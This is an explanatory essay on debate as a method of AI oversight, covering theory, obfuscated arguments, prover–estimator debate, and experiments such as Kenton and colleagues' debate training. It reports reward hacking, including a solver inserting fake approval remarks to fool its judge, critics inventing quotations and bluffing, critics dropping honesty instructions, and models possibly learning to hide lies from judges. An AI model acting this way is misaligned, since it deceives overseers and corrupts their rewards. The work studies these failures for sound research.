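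The same game could apply to open-ended requests. If a user asks where to go on holiday and the model says Alaska, the judge can't tell whether a better answer exists. An opponent can suggest Bali. The first model replies that the user's passport won't arrive in time, and the opponent answers that an express service takes two weeks. The judge only has to compare two destinations and decide whether the passport will arrive in time, rather than consider every possible destination.

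### How a dispute narrows to one checkable point

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has changed a program and claims that the change works, but the change is too long for the judge to read closely.

1. The opponent says that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input.
2. The first model traces the function on that input and argues that the value is right.
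3. The opponent picks one step of the trace, a call to a library of ready-made code, and says that the library doesn't behave as the first model claims.
4. The first model cites the library's documentation.
5. The opponent replies that the live system runs a different version from the one in the documentation.

The judge now only has to find out which version the live system runs.

Debates stay short because each follows a single line of argument, and a player who switches to another line loses. So the verdict is informative about the whole program only if the opponent chose its best objection. An opponent that attacks a correct function loses even if there is a bug elsewhere in the program.

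### What perfect players could prove to a limited judge

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require, to estimate how much debate could help a judge. Suppose the judge is a program with limited time (its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length). Alone, it can answer only questions it can solve in that time. If one model gives it a solution, it can also answer questions whose solutions are easy to check, like a completed sudoku (a class called NP). If two models debate in front of it, it can answer any question that a computer could answer with similarly limited memory, however long the computation took (a class called PSPACE).

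Suppose, for example, that the judge wants to know how many primes there are below one million, but has time to test only one number, not a million. The correct count is 78,498, and the first model claims 78,499. It must also give a count for each half of the range. Those two counts have to add up to its total, so at least one is wrong. The opponent picks a half with a wrong count, and the first model splits that half in the same way. They repeat this until, after 20 splits, only one number is left, and the judge tests it.

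The result assumes optimal play, in which both players always make the best possible move, however much computation that takes. Here the opponent needs the true count for each half to find the error. Irving and colleagues call the comparison an analogy for this reason, and don't expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

Their own experiment was much simpler. They trained a judge to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time. Two game-playing programs then saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. With six pixels chosen this way, the judge sided with the honest player on 88.9% of the images. That fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to one wrong digit in advance. The players couldn't misreport pixels, so this was an easier setting than a debate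 in words.

### How debate differs from prompt search

A debate opponent, like the critic in RLAC, attacks the answer and doesn't change the prompt, so debate can improve verdicts but doesn't find new situations in which the model fails. If no training prompt comes from a user who insists on a false belief about traffic lights, debates about other answers won't show how the model treats such a user. Irving and colleagues say they did not design debate to solve robustness problems, and they expect developers to need other methods alongside it.

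Debate could be combined with attacker–defender training. An attacker would write a prompt, the defender would answer, a critic would object, and the judge's verdict after the objection would determine the rewards for all three. The attacker could then look for prompts in areas where the judge is too weak to evaluate answers alone, such as technical advice. But the attacker and the critic would both gain whenever the judge rejected an answer, so the attacker could look for prompts on which the judge accepts false objections, and the critic would learn to make them. Mixing in prompts with known answers, and penalizing both the attacker and the critic for false objections to those answers, might limit this.

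RLAC and J-Zero each contain part of this design. RLAC has a trained critic, and J-Zero has a model that writes the prompts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) train models by debate on a fixed set of mathematics problems, so their experiments don't test the combination either.

Debate also helps more with some objectives than with others. A critic can help the judge check factual accuracy by supplying a fact, such as the boiling point of triphosgene. To show that an answer is sycophantic, the critic would have to know what the model would have told a different user, so a developer would have to let the critic query the model. Irving and colleagues suggest giving each player access to the other's internal activations. They expect this to make deliberate lies easy for the opponent to notice, though the opponent would still have to convince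 the judge that the other player had lied.

They want the judge to reward "I don't know" only if the model can defend it against an opponent who argues that the question has an answer. This gives the opponent a reason to expose needless abstention. It addresses the earlier problem with truthfulness, that someone has to decide which questions the model should have been able to answer. The judge needs sensible standards of proof, because one that accepts that nothing is ever certain would again reward a model that never answers.

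### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano report tests of debate with human players and judges, many on physics questions. They found ways to counter several dishonest tactics, such as evading questions or changing a word's meaning halfway through. But they had no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest player could often build a long argument with a mistake that neither side could locate.

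Suppose, for example, that a number is the product of two very large primes. A standard test quickly shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors would take far more computing than either player has. The dishonest player says that the number is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false but not which. If it challenges a range at random, the dishonest player divides that range into ten smaller ones and makes the same claim about each. After four rounds, the opponent has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of having followed the false claim. If it hasn't, the judge checks a true statement and the dishonest player wins.

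Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this particular argument, but the arguments about physics were harder to recognise. To defend a false answer, a player picks a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The player argues from that claim and then repeats the process. After ten steps, about five of the claims are false, and the player doesn't know which ones. With that many false claims, the player can easily support almost any conclusion.

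A judge can't just reject long arguments, because honest ones are often long too. Barnes and Christiano mapped out honest arguments for some of the physics questions and had about 30 claims in each before they were halfway through. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to favour the honest side. If a conclusion depends on 30 independent claims that are each 99% likely, it is only 74% likely. Whether a long argument is honest or dishonest, the judge hears one player say it is probably sound and the other say it must contain a flaw somewhere.

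They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for errors, or robust enough that its conclusion would be false only if it contained many errors. Experts know a great deal that they can't support with either kind of argument. A physicist may be rightly confident in a claim because of long experience, but unable to give a layperson a chain of steps to check.

### Prover–estimator debate

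One response is to make the players set out the full argument. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras describe a debate of this kind in which the player with the correct answer has the higher expected reward even if its computing power is limited. But the debate can no longer skip to a single disputed point.

Prover–estimator debate keeps that shortcut and gives the opponent an easier job. The prover makes a claim and breaks it into subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, only states how likely each subclaim is to be true and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks that subclaim down in turn.

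The prover earns most of its possible reward by catching the estimator in an error. In each round, it gains if the estimator's new probabilities conflict with its previous estimate in the direction the prover predicted. In the last round, the judge rules on the remaining claim directly, and the prover gains if the estimator was wrong about it in the predicted direction. The prover also gets a small opening reward, which is larger on average when the estimator assigns a high probability to the prover's main claim.

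In the large-number example, the estimator is given that one of the ten ranges contains a factor, so it assigns each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. The prover can gain only by finding an estimate that is wrong in a predictable direction, but it can't locate the factor either. A claim it picks at random is true nine times in ten, which matches the estimate, so the prover gains nothing from the obfuscated argument.

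An estimator could abuse this rule by casting a little doubt on every part of a true argument. The proof that an honest prover can still win therefore assumes that the argument is stable, meaning that slightly more doubt about each subclaim doesn't cause much more doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds do. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. A proof that needs all of its 100 steps is far less stable. If exactly one step is false and nobody knows which, each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, but the proof is certain to be wrong.

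Without a stable argument, an honest prover may lose, but a dishonest one still gains nothing on average. Stability therefore matters for usefulness, not safety. Three of the paper's authors found an error in how the first version of the proof defined stability and corrected it in a version dated July 2026.

The guarantee has practical limits:

- It covers the average over a given set of questions, not every question. An attacker that chose the questions would look for the exceptions.
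- The computing that the estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round. One factor in the bound is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.
- The reward for honesty can be tiny. With the drug example's stability and a decomposition four levels deep, an honest prover is sure of an average reward of only about 0.001, while the last round alone can be worth up to 1.

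Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a shorter account of the work, Barnes wrote that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the earlier post. She had always seen the problem as telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones that look the same, and a protocol that rejects both doesn't do that. Irving agreed that the proof leaves open how often honest players can find stable arguments. He also explained that the estimator has to know what the prover knows, since a much stronger prover could hide a flaw from it. Debate may make up for a weak judge, but it needs an opponent about as capable as the model it opposes.

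### A test with five pairs of models

Experiments on debate have had mixed results. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debate made judges more accurate when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found smaller gains or none when the judge had the same information as the debaters. The second setting is closer to the problem of a judge that sees everything but doesn't understand it well enough.

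Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested that setting without training any models. A stronger model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. For comparison, the judge also evaluates solutions with only the proposer's defense, which researchers call consultancy. Neither the proposer nor the critic has to argue for something it considers false.

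The experiments used 976 programming problems, for which hidden tests determine the right verdict, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must infer a rule from examples and produce a grid of colours. The score is the average of the judge's F1 for correct solutions and its F1 for incorrect ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. In the table, "checked" means the judge did some work of its own, such as tracing the program on an input. The "checked" figures cover a sample of the judge's correct verdicts.

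| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone, debater / judge (%) | Gain from adding a critic (points) | Verdicts checked, without → with critic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7 / 65.2 | 14.0 | 99 → 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5 / 12.5 | 14.0 | 88 → 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5 / 28.8 | 15.7 | 100 → 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7 / 59.0 | 1.4 | 82 → 31 |
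| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2 / 52.0 | −0.2 | 67 → 53 |

The critic helped three pairs and made no measurable difference to the other two, although the test could have missed gains of up to about three to five points. In the three pairs it helped, the judge mainly became less likely to approve wrong solutions. With the Gemini models, wrongly approved solutions fell from 18.3% to 8.3% of the total. This kind of improvement is more useful for training, because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for it.

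The gain for the larger Qwen pair depends on the judge's instructions. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own check. With simpler instructions, the score without a critic rose from 69.2 to 77.4, and the gain from the critic fell to 7.3 points. The original instructions had made the unaided judge worse, which exaggerated the benefit of debate. In one case under those instructions, the judge overruled two debaters who had rightly agreed that a program worked. It described a bug that the code already prevented, one line above the supposed error.

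Adding another advocate was not a substitute for criticism. For the two Qwen pairs, Elasky and colleagues added a second proposer that wrote and defended its own solution. The judge's score didn't change measurably for the larger pair and fell by 5.6 points for the smaller one.

Faulty tests can also make debate look worse than it is. In earlier work on another coding benchmark, BigCodeBench, the judge seemed to approve 90% of wrong solutions after a debate, compared with 30% when it saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues attribute this to errors in the benchmark, having found at least one problem in 57% of its tasks. One task asked for every day in a range, including both ends, but its test for a ten-day range accepted only nine values.

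### When the critic helps

Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between the pairs to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says instead of reporting it.

Both conditions were met in a programming problem from the larger Qwen pair. The program had to build a tree with a given number of nodes, where the sizes of all its branches add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected totals that were too small, but it set the limit too low. Without a critic, the judge went through the sample inputs and approved the program. When the critic pointed out that a tree with *n* nodes has a total of at least 2*n* − 1, the judge worked through a new case with three nodes, found that the program produced a total of 5 when the input asked for 3, and rejected the solution.

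With gpt-oss, a judge ignored a correct objection. The critic said that a program failed on input 0, where the right output was 1, and the program did in fact print 4. The judge wrote in a table that the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1. No such rule existed, yet the judge approved the program with 99% confidence.

How the critic compares with the unaided judge predicts whether debate helps. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was about as good as the unaided judge, so even a judge that followed every objection would have gained little. Being better at checking solutions than at producing them doesn't alone predict whether debate helps, because all five debaters had that advantage.

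Elasky and colleagues also tested the first condition by replacing the smaller judge with Qwen3.5-122B, which then judged its own debates. Without a critic, it scored 80.5, compared with 69.2 for the smaller judge. With a critic, the two judges scored almost the same (83.7 and 83.3). The better judge needed less help, so the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3.

The second condition has weaker support. It failed in the same two pairs as the first, so the results don't show whether it matters separately. Claude Opus alone also labelled how the judges had reached their verdicts, and no human checked its labels. The drop from 82% to 31% for gpt-oss is too large to be sampling error, but five pairs are too few to establish a rule. A developer could still measure both conditions on problems with known answers before relying on debate for other problems.

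### One objection was enough

Elasky and colleagues also gave the judge only the solution and the critic's opening statement, without the later rebuttals. In the three successful pairs, the verdicts matched those from full debates 94% to 99% of the time and the scores didn't differ measurably, so the rebuttals added computation without improving the verdicts.

This doesn't refute the theory that later rounds matter because they reduce a dispute to something the judge can check. These judges could see the whole problem and solution, and in the successful pairs they could usually follow the critic's first objection, so the test gives little information about disputes that need many rounds. It also gives little information about obfuscated arguments, because nobody had trained the proposer to deceive.

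No one had trained the critic to win, either. In the successful pairs, the judge's score ended within three points of the critic's own score. The judge was therefore mostly adopting the critic's opinion, which is safe only as long as the critic reports it honestly.

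## What happens when models are trained by debate

Training debaters to win rewards whatever persuades the judge, which may be a sound argument or a trick.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports an early experiment in which a judge made better decisions after the debaters had practised against copies of themselves. The researchers used reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers and assigned each debater one to defend. A model trained this way may help a judge choose, but it doesn't learn to choose better answers itself. Google DeepMind tested whether debate could teach models to do that.

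### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model acts as judge and supplies the reward. The judge here was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not itself trained. On its own, it could solve 66.7% of the held-out test problems. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the run a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

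Each round had four steps.

1. The model, acting as solver, reasons in private and then writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The same model, acting as critic, reads the visible solution and writes a critique. The limit was 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and longer critiques lost reward in proportion to the excess.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times independently.
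4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight votes go to the solver, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.

Both roles train at the same time. The program picks one turn, keeps everything before it fixed, generates several versions of that turn and reinforces those that lead to higher rewards.

When training by debate, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers only to measure progress. They also trained two comparison models. One faced the judge with no critic. A program rewarded the other by comparing its final answers with the true ones, and this second model gives a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues explain that after training, a developer would keep only the solver's first answer from the debate.

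### What the solver learned without a critic

When the solver faced the judge alone, its reward kept rising, but its accuracy rose and then fell. The solver had learned to add comments to its solutions suggesting that the judge or a critic had already approved them. These comments appeared about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training, and almost always by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

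In one example problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a pile during the day, in order, and a secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters?

The solver assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, so it counted only the possible sets of letters 1 to 7 still on the pile and answered 2⁷, or 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may bring it partway through the afternoon. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can go in any of *k* + 1 places in the typing order or be finished already, which makes *k* + 2 possibilities. Adding these up over all 128 sets gives 704.

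The solver's text didn't address this, but it included the remarks "Bob can't find flaws" and "Easy win". Bob is the critic's name, though this run had no critic. The judge approved the solution.

### What changed with a critic

The table shows each method's best accuracy on problems outside the training set.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy (%) | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6 | Fell |
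| Judge with a critic | 74.7 | Held |
| True answers | 77.3 | Levelled off |

Adding a critic recovered about 45% of the gap between using the judge alone and using the true answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). The 45% figure is uncertain because only one run used the true answers. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, when attempts at a hard problem tend to fail together.

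The stability matters more than the two-point difference, because to stop training at the 72.6% peak, a developer would have to know when accuracy starts to fall. Measuring that requires the correct answers, and a developer who had them could use them as the reward instead of relying on a judge.

The critic could be useful even when it had few words. In one problem, the solver had to find the smallest possible value of an expression. It relied on a condition that was necessary but not sufficient, and got about 15.86. The critic pointed out that at this value, an equation that needs three positive solutions has only one real solution. The judge rejected the answer. The true minimum is about 15.97.

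To see how long each role kept improving, Kenton and colleagues matched solvers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The solver improved for about the first 40% of the run, but the critic for only about the first 25%. The researchers don't know why accuracy then levelled off instead of continuing towards 77.3%.

Debate was also slower to train. Only half of each batch taught the model to solve problems, and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable.

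### How to tell that a judge is failing

A rising reward can mean that the solver is getting better or that the judge is getting worse. To tell these apart, Kenton and colleagues tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow the truth. It is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Let *a* be the number of right solutions the judge approves and *b* the number it rejects, and let *c* and *d* be the numbers of wrong solutions it approves and rejects. Then:

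MCC = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

The invented figures below are for 100 solutions, of which 73 are right.

| Judge | Right solutions approved (of 73) | Wrong solutions approved (of 27) | Verdicts that are right | Solver's average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70 | 12 | 85% | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Fooled by the solver | 72 | 24 | 75% | 0.96 | 0.22 |
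| Fooled by the critic | 30 | 2 | 55% | 0.32 | 0.32 |

A judge that approved everything would be right 73% of the time, so plain accuracy can hide the problem in the second row. The MCC falls whether the judge becomes too lenient or too harsh. In the DeepMind runs, the MCC declined steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one. Calculating it requires the correct answers, so a developer could track it only on problems where those are available.

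### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The judge could no longer solve most problems itself and had to rely on what the players wrote. The team compared three versions of the game: the solver alone, the solver with a critic, and a longer version in which the solver also answered the critique.

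The longest version worked best and the solver alone did worst, both in how well the judge's verdicts remained accurate and in the solver's accuracy. With the reply included, the solver trained under the weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as the one trained under the normal judge with a critic. The weakened judge's MCC started lower but declined at a similar rate, and Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level.

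In preliminary runs with the normal judge, the reply gave no advantage. Elasky and colleagues had also found that a capable judge needed only the critic's first objection. Extra turns seem useful mainly when the judge can't check an objection without help.

The debates were worse than these results suggest. With the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed. It invented quotations from the solution or falsely said that the solver had misread the problem, and it used bold type and capital letters for emphasis. Most of its valid objections concerned copying mistakes. When the solver could reply, it used capitals and accusations too. Neither player argued well, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics in this version, so letting the solver reply did some good.

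### Players told to mislead

In another set of runs, the researchers instructed the solver to give a wrong final answer and hide the mistake. Early in training it tried, sometimes clumsily. One visible solution contained the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

Accuracy started very low but climbed to about the same peak as in the ordinary runs, with or without a critic. Late in training, the solver was ignoring the instruction and solving the problems. Kenton and colleagues think it won more easily that way than by defending a wrong answer. As in the ordinary runs, the judge stayed more reliable when there was a critic.

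In some runs with the weakened judge, they also instructed the critic to argue for the wrong verdict. The solver again reached roughly its usual accuracy, but the critic kept inventing errors and the judge kept believing them. Training removed the solver's false answers because they lost votes, but it didn't remove the critic's false objections, which won votes.

The reward also overrode instructions to be honest. In most of the ordinary runs, the critic was instructed to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end. A critic told to present the strongest case against every solution ended up behaving the same way, so the instructions mattered little after enough training.

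A model can ignore an instruction more easily than it can unlearn a habit, though, and these runs don't test a model that learned to deceive in earlier training. Kenton and colleagues leave that test for future work.

### Where the critic went wrong

The critic has an advantage because it reads the solution before it writes. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. The solver's accuracy then collapsed. With a 150-word limit, the critic was still aggressive and sometimes dominated, but accuracy stayed stable.

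Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge by default unless developers restrict them. A word limit is a crude restriction, since it also prevents the critic from explaining a subtle error properly, and it didn't stop trivial objections. With the normal judge, the critic sometimes objected that a problem didn't specify whether its numbers were real or complex. These objections won a vote or two but seldom a majority.

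This design can tolerate dishonest critiques up to a point. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side of a case whatever the truth, and they care only about the solver's first answer. But a critic that wins just by being forceful doesn't show the solver what it got wrong.

To find out whether the critic could do better, the researchers froze the solver and used the true answers to train the critic in two ways. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for correctly saying whether a solution was right, but slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. The model could therefore learn to recognise errors more easily than to convince the judge of them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too noisy to learn from, or that its initial verdict may be too hard to change.

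The judge's task was also harder than necessary because it had to rule on the final answer, and flawed reasoning can still lead to the right number. Even after accepting an objection, the judge might have to solve the problem itself to know whether the answer was wrong, which removes some of the benefit of narrowing a dispute to one step.

### Other remedies that failed

The solver learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it scored one at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. In each comparison, the solution the judge preferred earned 1 and the other earned 0. In AdvGame, by contrast, comparisons had worked better than separate scores. The difference may arise because a comparison always produces a winner, even when both solutions are wrong, so style can decide the result. AdvGame's judge compared how well answers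 complied or deflected, and for that purpose the better of two imperfect answers is still worth imitating.

Requiring the solver to write short numbered steps also failed. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, perhaps because the format got in the way of the mathematics.

In preliminary tests, a debate with a frozen outside model as critic did no better than having no critic, so Kenton and colleagues consider it essential to train the critic alongside the solver. The research group Arcadia Alignment instead used a low-compute substitute for training, which was to sample many arguments and pick the most successful. In its tests, adding a critic helped, but optimising the critic brought no measurable further gain. This is weaker evidence about training, because selecting from samples can't produce a trick that the model would never have tried, but how much the critic has to learn remains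 an open question.

Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with a fifth of the problems, and the results show why a vulnerable judge is so damaging. The model rewarded for true answers improved faster on those problems but did worse on new ones. The model rewarded by the judge had a much smaller gap between old and new problems, but part of what carried over was the ability to fool the judge. A geometry technique helps only with certain problems, whereas confident language can work on any problem if the judge trusts it. Training on a few prompts where confident language fools the judge could therefore affect the model's answers to all kinds of prompts.

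### A similar experiment in which the critic fooled the judge

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. There the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct answers. In a four-turn version, the critic sometimes agreed with the solution at first and then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. Despite these problems, the solver's accuracy rose.

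The designs differed. Wells and colleagues used the MATH dataset, most of which their Qwen3-30B model could already solve, and limited the model's private reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, let the model reason at length and kept only the visible critiques short. They also trained all of the model's parameters. Kenton and colleagues think the easy dataset led Wells and colleagues to weaken their model artificially. The dataset may also have affected the critic, since a critic that earns reward only from rejections has few real errors to report when most solutions are right.

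The difference in critique length probably matters too, because the DeepMind critic also dominated when it had no word limit. But accuracy collapsed in those runs, whereas it rose for Wells and colleagues, so length can't be the whole explanation. Nobody can yet say which design choice was decisive, because there are so many differences and so few runs.

The invented figures above show how a solver can improve even when the critic has fooled the judge. In the last row of the table, the judge approves 41% of right solutions and 7% of wrong ones. Most right solutions lose, but being right still raises the solver's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Under the judge fooled by the solver, the approval rates are 99% and 89%, so being right adds only 10 points. The solver can therefore learn more from a judge that rejects many right solutions than from one that approves many wrong ones.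 But if the critic wins equally often against right and wrong solutions, the solver gains nothing by being right.

Prover–estimator debate has been tested less. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to use it to train models with one to eight billion parameters, but the models barely learned, so the results are weak evidence about the method.

### When there is no answer key

Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics because they could measure when the judge was wrong. They say the most important open question is whether the benefits extend to tasks without checkable answers, where they expect a judge to have more trouble telling sound reasoning from arguments that are merely persuasive or flattering.

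The critic's trivial objections are one reason for concern. In mathematics, the judge could work through a solution and see that an objection about real and complex numbers made no difference. But if a user asks whether to leave a job, and the critic objects that the answer didn't consider the user's pension, the judge can't calculate whether the omission matters. Almost any advice leaves something out, so a solver trained against such objections might learn to list every consideration without making a recommendation.

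Rewarding persuasion doesn't always make arguments worse. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) evolved debating instructions for models without changing the models themselves. Instructions selected for winning debates carried over to new reading-comprehension questions better than instructions selected for helping the judge find the truth. But in one run of 20 generations, deceptive strategies overtook rational ones in the last two generations.

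Kenton and colleagues hope that debate will prevent dishonesty from arising as a side effect of other training. They don't regard training on honesty datasets as its main use. For example, a coding agent rewarded for altering its tests may learn more generally that cheating is acceptable, and a critic that exposed the alteration could prevent that reward. This is a plausible way for debate to make models more honest, but their experiments measured only whether answers to mathematics problems were right.

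### A tournament of moral arguments

Another group at Google DeepMind trained a model on questions that have no answer key. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (October 2026), De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet tested whether rewarding good moral arguments leads to good moral judgment.

The researchers took 185 dilemmas from four classic novels, including *Les Misérables*. A language model expressed each dilemma in formal logic as a situation and two duties, and a program checked that a person could fulfil either duty but not both. This excluded dilemmas with an easy compromise and left 156. They combined each remaining dilemma with five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism, to make 780 prompts.

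For each prompt, a small Gemma 4 model wrote eight arguments from the assigned theory. The same model then judged all 28 pairs of arguments, once in each order. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. A statistical model turned the results into a strength score for each argument, and training reinforced the arguments with higher scores after a deduction for length.

The judge's preferences were fairly close to people's. When it compared pairs of arguments written by humans, it gave a consistent verdict in two thirds of them, and in 78.5% of those it picked the argument that people had rated higher. A much larger model scored 80.4% on the same measure.

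The table shows how the trained model did on existing tests of moral judgment and advice, in percent.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swap places | 14.3 | 6.6 |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5 | 6.2 |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, from both points of view | 45.3 | 44.0 |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2 | 7.5 |
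| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 |

The model became more decisive and more consistent, as the first two rows show. But it was about as likely as before to side with both parties to the same quarrel, and it questioned users' assumptions less often. It had mostly learned a style of arguing, using "must" and "should" more often and "because" and "though" less often, whichever ethical theory it was defending.

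De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts needs a premise to start from, and that the user's premise is the easiest one available. A test without training fits this explanation. With four selected examples in its prompt, the untrained model changed its verdict in only 2.1% of the reordered dilemmas, but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases.

The evidence comes from one small model, and the researchers trained each version only once. Two other versions, one with invented dilemmas and one that also trained the private reasoning, showed the same split between consistency and judgment. The small model itself scored the rows on indirect advice and framing, but the larger model's scores changed in the same direction.

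The arguments competed to make the best case from the same description of the facts. None responded to another, so this wasn't a debate, and none could win by showing that a rival relied on a one-sided story. A critic could be rewarded for showing that. It would still have only what the user had written, so it could point out that the other person's account was missing but not supply it.

### An experiment that nobody seems to have run

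No published experiment appears to have trained a model by debate and then measured its honesty, sycophancy or advice. The closest one is about negotiation. *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) gave two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model conflicting priorities, such as cutting costs and maximising quality, and had them discuss moral and practical dilemmas, including whether to confront a colleague who takes credit for shared ideas.

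If the copies agreed on a plan within seven turns, GPT-4o mini scored it from 0 to 5 for how well it expanded people's knowledge, care for others and capacity to act. If they didn't agree, the reward was 0. The model became much better at resolving conflicts and kept its general abilities. But this rule rewards pointing out a flaw only if doing so leads to a better agreement, whereas a debate critic is rewarded when the judge rejects the answer. Two negotiators can agree on a plan that rests on a false assumption, and Anantaprayoon and colleagues didn't test for that.

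Sycophancy would be a practical place to start. Kenton and colleagues used true answers only to check whether solutions improved as rewards rose, and paired prompts could provide the same check for advice. A developer could train a model by debate on personal conflicts and regularly test it on separate conflicts, each told once from each party's point of view. If the judge's scores rose while the model kept siding with whoever was speaking, the model would be learning to persuade.

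## Whether training removes a failure or hides it

Any judge of honesty will miss some lies. If training penalises only the lies the judge catches, a model can raise its reward by becoming honest or by telling only lies the judge misses. The reward is the same either way, so a developer who watches only the reward can't tell which has happened.

### Why honesty is the hard case

Judges make mistakes about every objective, but their mistakes do more damage when the objective is honesty. When a harm classifier misses instructions for a weapon, a person can still see them in the output. When a checker misses a wrong date, the model usually had the date wrong itself and wasn't choosing an error to get past the checker. A model that lies has the true answer and gives a false one, so it can also choose which false answer to give. If training teaches it to choose false answers that the judge misses,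 it ends up more deceptive than it was before training.

The argument that training may teach concealment has four premises:

1. The judge misses some lies.
2. Its misses follow a pattern, so some kinds of lie are safer than others.
3. The model can learn the pattern from its rewards.
4. A lie that the judge misses earns at least as much as an honest answer.

If all four hold, a model that tells only safe lies scores at least as well as an honest one, so the reward does not favor honesty. The first two premises are realistic for any automatic judge. The third depends on how many different answers the model tries during training. The fourth depends on the task. If users like being flattered, a lie the judge misses scores higher than the truth. But a model that starts out honest may stay honest on tasks where lying gains nothing. So the argument shows only that concealment is possible. Consistency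 training for sycophancy avoids the first premise, because no judge scores the answers.

Only evidence that was not used in training can show whether training removed a failure or hid it. The figures below are invented and give the number of lies in 100 conversations.

| Model | Lies the training judge catches | All lies on the training prompts | All lies in unfamiliar situations |
|---|---|---|---|
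| Before training | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Has become honest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conceals its lies | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Is honest only in situations like the training prompts | 0 | 0 | 35 |

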